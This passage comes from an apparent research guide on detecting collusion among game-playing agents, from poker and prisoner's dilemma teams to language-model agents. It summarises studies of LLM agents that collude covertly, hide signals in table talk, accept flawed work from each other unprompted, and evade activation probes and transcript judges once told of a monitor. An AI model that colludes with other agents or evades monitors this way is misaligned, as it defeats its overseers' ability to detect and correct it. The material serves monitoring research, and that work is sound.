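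**Agents may adapt during a match.** If Arnold always meets Brenda before Fiona, any gradual change in his play will look like a preference for one of them. Playing the sessions in random order prevents this. Agents must also forget a deal before they replay it. The University of Alberta's *Poker Chips versus Silicon Chips* points out that duplicate matches are possible because programs can restart with no memory of earlier play.

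But a restart also erases any alliance that the agents built through repeated favours. The organiser should restart the agents only between matches, and make each match long enough for an alliance to form. The organiser can then compare early hands with late ones to see whether the pair effect was there from the start.

We can't erase a person's memory of a deal before they play it again. Rubin and Watson (2011), in *Computer poker*, explain that matches between professionals and the program Polaris used two people, so that neither had to play the same cards twice. Using two people works for measuring whether people play better than a program, but another professional can't replace Arnold in a test of whether Arnold favours Brenda.

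Archived games can't be rerun with the seats swapped, so the investigator has to look for swaps that happened naturally. In poker, the dealer's position moves round the table after every hand, so each player regularly acts first and last, but their neighbours stay the same until someone moves or leaves. To tell whether Arnold favours Brenda or the seat she is in, the investigator needs some sessions with Brenda on Arnold's left and others with her on his right.

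Players also choose where to sit. A skilled player may try to sit on a reckless opponent's left to act after them, and friends may play together only at certain times or stakes. The investigator can compare sessions with similar opponents and stakes, and shuffle labels only among those. If Arnold and Brenda always sat in the same order against the same people, their records contain no swap to analyse.

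## Testing whether copies of one policy help one another

Replacing the partner works badly when Arnold and Brenda are copies of one program, because the only exact match for Brenda is a third copy, which Arnold might favour too.

Copies of one policy act alike, so their actions are correlated even if each copy cares only about its own payoff. If the policy has a habit that happens to help a neighbour, as the accidental colluders in poker did, its copies will look like partners whenever they play together.

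Many game programs learn by self-play, playing against copies of themselves and shifting towards whatever earns more. Such a program adapts to opponents who share its conventions, and a newcomer with different conventions may do badly against it. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, where each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but players who have learned different spacings may end up crowded together.

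Suppose the ring is a clock face and three players choose positions at once. Each player's score is the number of hours to the nearest rival clockwise plus the number to the nearest rival counterclockwise, so the scores always add up to 24. Program X has learned to pick 12, 4 and 8 o'clock in the first, second and third seats. Program Y, trained separately, picks 2, 10 and 6. Three copies of either program score 8 each. When one Y joins two Xs, the Y averages 6.67 over the three seats and each X averages 8.67. When one X joins two Ys, the X averages 6.67 and each Y averages 8.67. The majority gains because its members choose positions well apart from each other, although neither program is trying to help its copies or can tell which players they are.

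### The copy-count test

The copy-count test measures how much copies of a policy gain from each other's presence. The organiser seats one copy with a fixed set of outsiders, which run other policies, then replaces outsiders with more copies and records the payoff per copy each time. The agents rotate through the seats, and the outsiders take turns being replaced.

It isn't enough to check whether the payoff per copy rises. In a constant-sum game, a strong program earns less as copies of it fill the table, because there are fewer weak players left to win from. Suppose Arnold is a program that wins 12 chips per game against Brenda, Charles and Diana, or 4 from each. If a second copy takes Diana's seat and neither copy has an edge over the other, each should win 4 from Brenda and 4 from Charles. In general, if one copy wins w₁ at a table with n seats, each of k copies should win

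wₖ = w₁ × (n − k)/(n − 1).

The results might be:

| Copies of Arnold | Expected per copy | Actual per copy | Actual per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +12 | +12 | −4 |
| 2 | +8 | +11 | −11 |
| 3 | +4 | +8 | −24 |

Two copies each win 3 chips more than expected, and three copies each win 4 more, so the drop in payoff per copy from 12 chips to 8 does not rule out collusion. With three copies, the one remaining outsider loses 24 chips instead of the expected 12. A table of four copies cannot show whether they help one another, because they can only win chips from each other.

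The formula assumes that Arnold's edge over Brenda doesn't depend on who else is playing, which is rarely quite true. A better comparison is to seat Arnold with Fiona, an equally strong program trained separately. If Arnold wins 8 chips alongside Fiona and 11 alongside a copy, the extra 3 come from playing with a copy. If Arnold wins 11 alongside Fiona too, the formula was wrong and the result doesn't show that copies help one another.

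Even a real excess doesn't show why copies do better together. In the lemonade game, the average score rises from 6.67 for a lone X to 8.67 for a pair without any favouritism. The organiser can check for this by giving the outsiders copies too. If Fiona's program gains as much when it has the majority, shared conventions are the likely cause. If only Arnold's program gains, the investigator has more reason to look for recognition or favouritism.

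### Five copies of Pluribus

The best-known match between a person and several copies of one program is in Brown and Sandholm's paper on Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Two professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands against five copies. Each received $2,000, and whoever did better against the program received another $2,000. The two players lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, with a standard error of 15. Elias lost 40 mbb per hand (standard error 22) and Ferguson lost 25 (standard error 20).

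Brown and Sandholm state that the copies "could not intentionally collude" because Pluribus doesn't adapt to its opponents or know who they are. This is a good argument against favouritism based on a name or on earlier hands, but a program that knows no names could still recognise a copy by an unusual sequence of bets. However, Pluribus's training gave it no reason to learn such a signal, because each copy learned to raise its own winnings and there were no other kinds of player to distinguish from copies.

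Shared conventions could still have helped the copies, because Pluribus trained by playing against copies of itself. The paper's other match allows a rough check. In that match, one copy played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. By the copy-count formula, five copies should have won a total of 48 mbb per hand from a single professional. They won 32, so there is no sign that shared conventions gave them an extra gain.

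However, the check is too imprecise to rule out an extra loss. The difference of −16 has a standard error of about 29, so the professional's true loss could be anywhere from 73 mbb below the expected figure to 41 above it. The outsiders also differed between the matches, since 13 other professionals took turns in the one-copy match. Even with the same people in both matches, detecting an extra loss of 20 mbb would take about 167,000 hands in each.

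The Pluribus experiment tested whether the program could beat professionals, and the results support the conclusion that it could. Testing whether the copies help one another would also require Elias and Ferguson to play at tables with one to four copies, and against five strong programs from separate training runs.

### Whether alliances arise in training

Hughes and colleagues trained learners on the penny game, and the learners missed a profitable alliance. The neural networks they trained on a longer game, Gifting, missed one too. In Gifting, three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one chip of their own colour to a rival or discard it. When no player has any chips of their own colour left, the players with the most chips share a prize of 1.

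If everyone throws their chips away, the game is a three-way draw worth a third each. Two players who trade gifts instead would get half each and leave the third with nothing. But a player may not return a gift, in which case the giver has only helped a rival. Three independent learners soon stopped giving and settled for the three-way draw.

The researchers then replaced one learner with a bot that always copied another learner's last choice. The copied learner discovered that its gifts were returned, and it reached a two-way draw with the bot. Alliances also formed when players could sign binding contracts to exchange chips, and when they were penalized for breaking a contract. So these learners could form alliances when something else made their partners reliable, but they did not create that reliability themselves.

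These results date from 2020 and come from a game with 15 moves. Each learner also had its own network, whereas in self-play one policy usually occupies every seat. Self-play produced different results in Diplomacy, where players need temporary allies to make progress. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human games and tested it in games with one agent of one kind against six copies of another. DORA seems to have reached an equilibrium in which outsiders could not compete. Even agents from a separate run of the same training method could not compete, apparently because each run had settled on different conventions. This is the lemonade problem in a game with seven players and far more possible moves.

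The result shows that copies can do well at an outsider's expense even when nobody built them to collude. DORA may not have recognised its copies, since an outsider among six of them may do badly simply because it doesn't play the move that the others expect.

The same ambiguity affects matches between people and copies. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) reports 35 games that one expert played against six copies of each of three programs. The paper treats a score below 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, as a sign that the expert could not exploit the program. But a low score could also mean that six players with the same conventions are hard for any outsider to beat.

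*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) distinguishes two designs. The first puts one newcomer against six copies of another policy, to test whether the newcomer's policy could invade a population of those copies. The second draws all seven players at random from a mixed pool, to test how well an agent plays with a variety of others. A program that does much better among its copies than in a mixed pool depends on conventions it shares with them, so an investigator should report both results.

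Developers have since tried to limit the problem. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), one training setup did not feed updates to the move-proposing network back into self-play, so that play would not drift from human conventions. The paper's final evaluation placed one agent with six people in each of 200 games. This prevents copies from outnumbering the people, but it can't show what copies would do together.

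Copy-count tests should now take little computing time in some games. Generals.io is a game of armies on a map, and the simulator released with *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a free-for-all mode and runs tens of millions of frames per second on one graphics processor.

### Programs that recognised their teammates

Some copies have cooperated by design. In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton won an iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament with programs that recognised one another by their opening moves. In this game, two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores nothing. Only two programs play at a time, but all the programs play one another and the highest total wins, so one entrant can help another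 rise in the ranking.

*New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004) reported that Southampton entered 60 programs. The team's own paper, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), puts the number at 112 of the 223 entries, in four teams of 28. A rival team also counted 112.

Each team had a leader and many ordinary members. They worked as follows:

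1. Every program opened with a fixed sequence of moves, whatever its opponent did. The leader had one sequence and the members another.
2. Each program compared its opponent's opening with the team's two sequences.
3. Two members who recognised each other cooperated for the rest of the game.
4. A member who recognised the leader kept cooperating while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points per round and the member nothing.
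5. Members defected against everyone else. The leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders, cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move.

#### What the scores show

Southampton's programs took the first three places in the main league with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points, while the best program from any other team had 100,611 (Slany and Kienreich, *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*). According to Grossman, the programs that had sacrificed their own scores were at the bottom of the table. Finding one team's entries at both the top and the bottom is a warning sign of collusion, especially if the winner's ordinary strategy is unremarkable.

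An analyst can check whether a team's agents help one another by removing them and recalculating everyone's average. *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance* (Au, 2006) used this method on the 2005 tournament, leaving out each entrant's agents in turn. A leader that ranks high because of its teammates should drop when their games are removed.

Rogers and colleagues also ran simulations that amount to a copy-count test. They kept the same 18 outsiders and increased the team from two players to five. Each move had a one-in-ten chance of coming out wrong. The table gives average points per round.

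| Team size | Leader | Average member | Plain tit-for-tat | Best outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.344 | 2.219 | 2.207 | 2.347 |
| 3 | 2.427 | 2.246 | 2.168 | 2.298 |
| 4 | 2.503 | 2.272 | 2.133 | 2.256 |
| 5 | 2.568 | 2.294 | 2.103 | 2.218 |

Plain tit-for-tat is a useful control because the leader plays the same way as it does against outsiders. As the team grows, the leader's advantage over plain tit-for-tat rises from 0.14 to 0.47 points per round, which skill can't explain, and every outsider does worse.

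The sacrificed members don't finish last in this table, and in the teams of four and five they beat every outsider. Errors disrupt cooperation between ordinary players, because one accidental defection can start a long run of retaliation. Members who have recognised each other ignore such accidents, and they gain more this way than they give the leader. An organiser who repeatedly removed the player with the lowest total to break up the team would only help it. In simulations of that format, teams of three or more won every time.

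#### What the moves show, and how noise affects them

The moves reveal more than the scores. A member opens the same way against everybody, then always cooperates or always defects, depending on how its opponent opened. An investigator can sort a member's games by the opponent's opening and look for this split. If the programs are available, the investigator can also run an impostor that copies the opening and see whether it triggers the sacrifice.

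The impostor has to keep behaving like a teammate, because the competition programs checked for expected behavior and started defecting if they didn't see it. It also needs the leader's sequence, since members make sacrifices only for the leader. Tournament opponents had little chance to learn that sequence because each pair of programs met only once, but an investigator can replay a program as often as necessary.

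Errors make signalling harder. If each move goes wrong with probability 0.1 and the sequence has L moves, two teammates recognise each other only if all 2L moves come out right, which has probability

0.9²ᴸ.

This is 53% for three moves and 23% for seven. However, an outsider is more likely to play a short sequence by accident. With two secret sequences of L moves, the chance of this is 2/2ᴸ on average, or 25% for three moves and 1.6% for seven. In the simulations, the best length was about seven moves without errors and three with them.

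The team solved the problem with an error-correcting code, a standard method for sending messages over an unreliable line. Their best code spread a five-move identity over 15 moves and could correct up to three mistakes. It raised the chance of recognition to 89% and lowered the chance of accepting an outsider to about 6%. With this code, errors helped small teams because they hurt outsiders more. A team of three won 36% of tournaments without errors and 86% with them. An investigator searching noisy records should therefore count near matches as well, because a search for exactly matching openings would miss most of the signals.

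#### An honest program that looked guilty

Slany and Kienreich entered colluding programs, including a pair under the name of an invented student, which the organisers apparently never noticed. They also nearly accused an innocent rival of collusion. In a 2005 league that allowed one entry per team, their honest program OmegaTitForTat finished second, 1.2% behind a program called APavlov. Two of the lowest-scoring entries had played the same opening moves and then cooperated with APavlov while it kept defecting. It looked as if they had signalled to APavlov and then sacrificed their own scores to raise its score.

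But the two entries had also cooperated with OmegaTitForTat while it defected, and its designers knew they had made no deal. Both leading programs are designed to restore cooperation after a mistake, and the moves they use to do this seem to have triggered a weakness in the losing entries. Slany and Kienreich concluded their suspicion was most likely wrong. Before treating a sequence of moves as a secret signal, an investigator should check whether honest programs that play the same moves get the same treatment.

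They also proved that no general procedure can always determine, for any two programs, whether one will eventually exploit the other in this way. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is known to be impossible. This matters less in practice because a tournament game lasts a limited number of rounds, so an organiser can run the programs and see what they do. But testing every possible opening would take far too long, and a rare signal may never appear.

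### Giving agents false labels

Agents that can read, such as language models, can be told whom they are playing. In a false-label test, the organiser sometimes tells an agent that a stranger is a copy, or that a copy is a stranger. This separates the effect of sharing a policy from the effect of believing in a shared identity. Suppose Arnold passes these amounts to another player:

| The other player is | Introduced as a copy | Introduced as a stranger |
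|---|---|---|
| A copy | +9 | +3 |
| A stranger | +7 | +1 |

Being labelled a copy is worth 6 chips to a player, whether or not it is one, while actually being a copy is worth only 2. A third condition should leave out the labels, because mentioning identity at all may affect how agents play. The test doesn't work on a program like Pluribus, which has no way to take in a label. For such a program, the nearest equivalent is to add an impostor that copies a suspected signal.

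#### True and stated model family

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind in an elimination game called Exclusion. The agents were several copies each of up to five open-weight language models from different families. In every round, each agent voted to remove one player and sent its vote and a short message to two others of its choice. A player who received about two-thirds of the votes left the game. The group succeeded if it shrank to a set size before the rounds ran out.

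Some groups saw no family names, some saw the true ones, and some saw shuffled ones, so that every agent had a false identity. The researchers ran 50 games in each condition. They recorded how often an agent's next vote matched one that another agent had just sent it, and used this to sort the agents into communities. They then compared the communities with the model families, using a score that is near 0 if the two groupings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. These are the scores for groups with equal numbers from each family:

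| Names shown, and grouping tested | 9 agents | 12 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; true families | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| True names; true families | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Shuffled names; stated families | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Shuffled names; true families | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Copies of the same model banded together only when they had labels, and when the labels were false, they grouped by label rather than by actual model. Colour labels worked as well as family names. In groups of 12 with shuffled colours, the score was 0.75 for the stated colour and −0.01 for the real model. Even without labels, text from a model's own family was slightly more predictable to it, but this did not lead the models to form groups.

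The study is strong evidence that these models respond to labels, but it is weak evidence about collusion because the whole group succeeded or failed together and no agent lost anything by being voted out. The communities also reflect whose votes agents adopted, not whom they harmed. Agents with no reason to prefer one victim over another might use a label just to reach agreement. If so, this worked poorly, since groups of 12 with true labels succeeded only 0.61 times as often as groups without labels.

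#### When favouritism has a cost

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether group labels still matter when doing a favour means giving up points. The study covered 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the main experiments, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. An agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other group. In one version it could not keep any points, so it gave up nothing by favouring its own group. In the second version it could keep as many as it liked.

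The label effect is how many more points an agent gives its own group than the other group because it can see the labels. The history effect is how much this gap grows after ten rounds in which the agents share points and see one another's choices. Both are measured in points out of ten.

| Model | Label effect, free → costly | History effect, free → costly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 → 1.84 | 0.42 → 3.77 |
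| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 → 4.36 | 0.76 → 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 → 2.25 | 0.43 → 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 → 1.27 | 5.29 → 7.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 → 2.73 | 1.91 → 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 → −0.08 | 0.00 → 0.07 |

Among the 12 OpenAI models with a large label effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 once giving required a sacrifice. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points almost evenly in both versions of the game.

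The label effect fell partly because an agent that keeps some points has fewer to divide. When Chen let GPT-4.1 mini keep points, it kept about four. If it had favoured its group as strongly with the remaining six, the label effect would have fallen from 6.2 to about 3.7. The effect fell to 2.6 in that trial and 1.8 in the main experiment, so being able to keep points seems to have weakened the favouritism as well.

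When giving required a sacrifice, the agents' behaviour depended more on what they had seen than on the label. Chen also gave agents invented histories. Favouritism nearly disappeared if the histories showed the groups treating each other equally, and agents favoured the other group if their own group had done so. This held for all 15 OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, which had shown almost no favouritism after real play. The size of the history effect depended on the prompt's wording, and a plainer version removed the effect completely for GPT-4.1 mini.

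These were one-off decisions about sharing points rather than moves in a competitive game, but they suggest how to design a false-label test for such a game. The organiser should include some decisions where helping a supposed copy hurts the agent's own result and others where it doesn't, as in kingmaking, because a label may affect only the second kind. The test should also compare early games with late ones, because agents that ignore a label at first may start to favour their supposed copies after watching them favour each other.

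## Reading messages and internal states of language-model players

Language-model players leave two kinds of evidence that other players don't: the text they write to each other and the model's internal activations while it writes. Either could help distinguish an alliance from shared habits when the game record fits both.

### Using a model to judge transcripts

A long match produces more text than people can read, so researchers often use another language model as a judge. The judge receives a transcript and a question, and returns a score. Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate collusion, averaged its scores over three versions of the question, and checked them against human ratings. Mohsin and Rahman asked their judges whether a particular agent was secretly coordinating with others, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Their question also listed things that don't count as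 evidence, such as agreeing with the majority.

Messages can reveal intent more directly than moves. If Arnold offers Brenda a truce and she accepts, the investigator knows the terms of their agreement and when it began. But agents may not do what they write. Nakamura and colleagues use the phrase "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude and then often choose innocent actions. Agents can also act collusively without writing that they plan to. When the researchers gave 19 models private channels without instructing them to collude, coalition advantage, their regret-based measure, rose in 11 models, but the judge's rating rose by at least one point out of five in only 2. The correlation between the two measures across the models was −0.24, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

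A message may also echo the prompt, as the promises in Liar's Bar may have done. Investigators therefore need to see the agents' instructions as well as their conversation.

**Two agents may be colluding even if the transcript shows no sign of it.** They may use a private channel that the record omits, cooperate without exchanging messages, or hide meaning in ordinary-looking text. In 57% of the collusion attempts that Mohsin and Rahman staged, no colluder publicly argued for the group's target before the vote. To find out how much any reader could learn from the public discussion, they trained a classifier on every agent's stated position in every round. When set to falsely flag 1% of non-colluding groups, it caught 5% of all attempts and none of those without public advocacy for the target. Attempts without such advocacy usually failed, but an investigator would still want to know about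 them.

Rose and colleagues tested judges on blackjack games in which one player kept track of the cards and used table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. They ran 20 games with such a pair and 20 without.

| Judge | Extra help | Collusive games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of the scheme | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description and examples | 2 | 0 |
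| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the scheme | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of the scheme | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of collusion in committees | 11 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes once it had examples of the right kind of collusion, but an investigator often won't know what kind to expect. The correlation between bets and the card count averaged 0.42 for the partner and was close to zero for everyone else. In single games the partner's correlation ranged from −0.88 to 0.95, so a test based on bets would need several games.

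### What a probe measures

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. In Qwen3-32B, each list has 5,120 numbers. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists. They collect activations from agents they know to be colluding and from honest ones, and fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. A new agent's score is

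s = z · d,

where z is the agent's activations, put on a common scale, and d is the weights. With only two activations, 1.2 and −0.5, and weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the score would be 0.96 − 0.30 = 0.66.

Rose and colleagues recorded activations at the end of agents' public messages, from five layers near the middle of each model.

### From one agent to an unknown group

If the investigator already suspected Arnold and Brenda, their two scores would be enough. Usually, though, the investigator wants to know whether any group at the table is colluding. HELIOS, the statistical framework that Rose and colleagues developed, treats this as a *composite hypothesis*, one that covers many possibilities. One standard approach, the generalised likelihood-ratio test, finds the group that best explains the scores and compares that explanation with one in which nobody colludes.

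Which test works best depends on how many players collude and how strongly it affects their scores. The researchers know of no test that is best in every case, so they tried five statistics:

- *Peak Suspicion* is the highest score at the table.
- *Deception Split* is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest.
- The *Asymmetry Probe* is a classifier that combines the split with the scores' mean, variance and range.
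- *Sorted Concatenation* joins the agents' full activations, in order of score, and trains a classifier on the result.
- *Activation Alignment* ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are, averaged over all pairs.

The first two are likelihood-ratio tests only if the agents' scores are independent and normally distributed, which is unlikely when agents respond to one another. They can also disagree:

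| Scores of four agents | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 1.9, 0.2, −0.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

In the second row, something about the game may have raised everyone's score, and only Deception Split allows for that. But it also assumes exactly two colluders. Mohsin and Rahman removed this assumption by comparing the top k of n agents with the rest, for every possible k:

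S(k) = √[k(n − k)/n] × (average of the top k − average of the rest).

For the first row, S is 1.27 for a group of one, 2.00 for two and 1.39 for three, so the method picks the top two agents. It named almost exactly the right agents in the committees tested. This result mostly reflects the probe's ability to tell which agents had been told to collude.

### Results on NARCBench

Rose and colleagues' benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts. *Core* has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four votes between two options, such as which patient should receive a liver. The researchers ran each scenario once with two colluders and once with none, and trained probes on the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders coordinated and voted as planned. *Transfer* has 36 scenarios of six other kinds, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing. *Stego* is the blackjack game.

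The table gives AUROC, which Mohsin and Rahman's tests also used. It is the chance that a random collusive run scores higher than a random honest one, and guessing would give 0.5. Each cell shows the best result among the five statistics, then the average of all five. The probes were trained only on committees.

| Model | Transfer | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93, 0.87 | 1.00, 1.00 |
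| Qwen3-32B | 0.88, 0.78 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.86, 0.75 | 1.00, 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72, 0.64 | 0.99, 0.71 |

The best statistic scored 1.00 for every model on committees from subject areas that the probes had not seen. These best scores overstate what an investigator could expect, because an investigator has to choose a statistic before knowing the answer. For GPT-OSS-20B playing blackjack, the five statistics scored between 0.40 and 0.99.

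A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most collusive runs when few false alarms are allowed. With Llama-3.1-70B on Transfer, the best statistic caught only 38% of collusive runs at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. Mohsin and Rahman point out that no part of Transfer or Stego has more than 36 honest runs, which is too few to measure a 1% rate, so the limit in effect allows no false alarms. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger Transfer games. With two colluders among eight agents instead of four, Peak Suspicion for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.84 to 0.51, though blackjack results stayed near 1.00.

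Agents may also try to avoid detection. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents about the monitor and told colluders to evade it, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

In Mohsin and Rahman's tests with agents that refused to collude, the instruction to collude misled detectors. The strongest probe flagged 59% of the groups in which the agents told to collude neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. Rose and colleagues record activations while the instruction to collude is still in the colluders' context, which could explain some of NARCBench's near-perfect scores.

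The researchers also trained a probe on the activations of agents that had chosen freely whether to join. In new scenarios, it separated joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98. It still scored 0.73 on agents that had been told to collude or refuse, after the researchers removed the instruction from the context, so activations seem to contain some information about the decision. However, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best version of the probe detected only 45% of attempts.

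In another test, some agents had a collusive goal that was trained into their weights and appeared in none of the prompts. The instruction-trained probe separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.99, but at its old threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups.

### Collusion that nobody requested

When an alliance arises during play, there is no instruction for a probe to detect. Rose and colleagues tested their committee-trained probes on *Verdict*, a setting based on work by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two Qwen3 agents repeatedly accept or reject each other's work. A software fault stops the agents from sending enough information for the work to be checked properly, but they sometimes accept it anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive.

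Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three statistics did no better than chance. According to a Claude judge, the agents mentioned coordinating in only 2 of the 229 rounds. The researchers say that some agents may have used poor judgement rather than colluded. The low scores could mean that the probes missed real collusion, or that many of these rounds contained none.

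Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on episodes that Shi and colleagues released, and it scored 0.50. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.89 on the same episodes, because the agents discussed their collusion openly. Collusion that nobody requested can therefore be easy or hard to find in the text, depending on the setting.

In a second test by Rose and colleagues, agents could share a forbidden solution on a message board. Some statistics reached about 0.7, but only four agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution, and the probe came from a different model. This is too little evidence to show that probes work on emergent collusion.

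### Looking for what only one pair shares

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) introduced J-PACT, which needs no labelled examples. It uses the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model is disposed to output, whether or not it outputs them. J-PACT looks for words that two agents share with each other more than with other agents.

Suppose "conceal" makes up 16% of the word weights for Arnold, 9% for Brenda, and 1% each for Charles and Diana. J-PACT measures sharing by the geometric mean, which for Arnold and Brenda is √(0.16 × 0.09) = 0.12. It then subtracts the average for the mixed pairs, which have one member inside the pair and one outside:

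0.12 − (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.03)/4 = 0.085.

Negative results count as zero. The result would also be zero if all four agents had the same weight on a word, so words that the game makes equally prominent for every agent don't raise the score. J-PACT averages each pair's results over words, layers and turns, and the highest pair average is the run's score.

The method requires all agents to run on the same model, because activations from different models are not comparable. It also requires them to have the same role, because two honest agents in similar roles would share words that the others lack.

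Molinari and Bettineschi tested J-PACT on NARCBench with four models. Each cell gives J-PACT's AUROC, then the trained probes' AUROC, averaged over the five statistics.

| Model | Core | Transfer | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.84, 0.99 | 0.44, 0.70 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.56, 0.80 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.53, 0.77 | 0.96, 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.87, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.65 | 1.00, 1.00 |
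| Average | 0.92, 0.99 | 0.52, 0.73 | 0.99, 1.00 |

On Core, J-PACT scored 0.921 and the probes scored 0.993. Guessing would score 0.5, so J-PACT kept 85% of the probes' advantage over guessing. Its average score rose from 0.78 with one round of discussion to 0.92 with three. On Transfer, where agents have different roles and the researchers observed each one only once, J-PACT did no better than chance.

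When J-PACT flagged a Core run, it named either the colluding pair or the other two agents 99% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice. The researchers call this naming the pair "up to its complement". With four players, J-PACT compares Charles and Diana with the same four mixed pairs as Arnold and Brenda. If the honest players share words of their own, perhaps about being fair, they can score as high as the colluders, so the result shows how the players split into pairs but not which pair is colluding.

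J-PACT's results, too, may reflect the agents' instructions rather than collusion, because the colluders share a private briefing and NARCBench has no runs in which two agents share an innocent one. The models also processed existing transcripts instead of playing, so their activations may not reflect their own decisions.

Molinari and Bettineschi also found that, just before replying, 86 of 100 DeepSeek-V4-Flash colluders had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among their strongest, compared with 33 of the same agents under honest instructions. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because they chose the words from those unusually common among the same colluders.

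### What access each method needs

| Method | Access | Labelled collusion | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on game records | Moves and payoffs | No | None specific to language models |
| Transcript judge | Messages, ideally including private ones | Optional, but sometimes very helpful | A capable judge |
| Probe | Every agent's activations | Yes | Training for each model |
| J-PACT | Every agent's activations | No | Same model and role, and a lens for that model |

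Only the provider of a closed model can obtain its activations. If the weights are open, an investigator can recover the activations after a match by running the saved text through the model again, provided the record includes each agent's full prompt and everything it had read.

### Carrying the methods over to competitive games

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on committees and office tasks, not competitive board or card games. Even in NARCBench's blackjack, everyone plays against the house, so the card counters don't take chips from the honest players. It isn't yet clear how well the methods would detect an alliance in poker or Diplomacy.

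**A collusion detector must not flag ordinary bluffing.** Poker players routinely conceal and mislead. A probe trained on committees, where honest agents have no reason to do either, might flag every bluff. J-PACT would cancel whatever all the players share, but two players who happen to bluff in the same hand could still look like partners.

J-PACT would also have to account for differences in seat, hand and position, which lead honest players to think about different things. Averaging over many hands with rotated seats might help, but nobody has reported trying it.

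The honest comparison games should come from the game under investigation and include the same controls as Mohsin and Rahman's, plus copies with compatible habits. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committees and code review, it still ranked agents well, but a threshold intended to produce a 1% false-alarm rate produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other.

Finally, the scores should predict which players favour each other. An investigator could record activations before each move and check whether high-scoring pairs then pass each other more payoff than other pairs do in similar positions. Activations recorded after a move might only reflect that move.

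## From suspicion scores to a verdict

Rankings from collusion tables, p-values from permutation tests and scores from probes point to suspicious pairs. Someone still has to decide which pairs to investigate, what to conclude about them and whether to punish anyone.

### Testing many pairs

Among 14 innocent agents, a 5% threshold flags about 4.6 of the 91 pairs on average. If the 91 results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁹¹, or about 99%.

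The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many colluders unless there are a lot of games.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the average share of innocent pairs among those it flags. The analyst sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m,

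and flags the k pairs with the lowest p-values. Setting q = 0.10 means that, on average, no more than 10% of the flagged pairs will be innocent. Suppose these are the five lowest of 91 p-values, and all the others are above their limits:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
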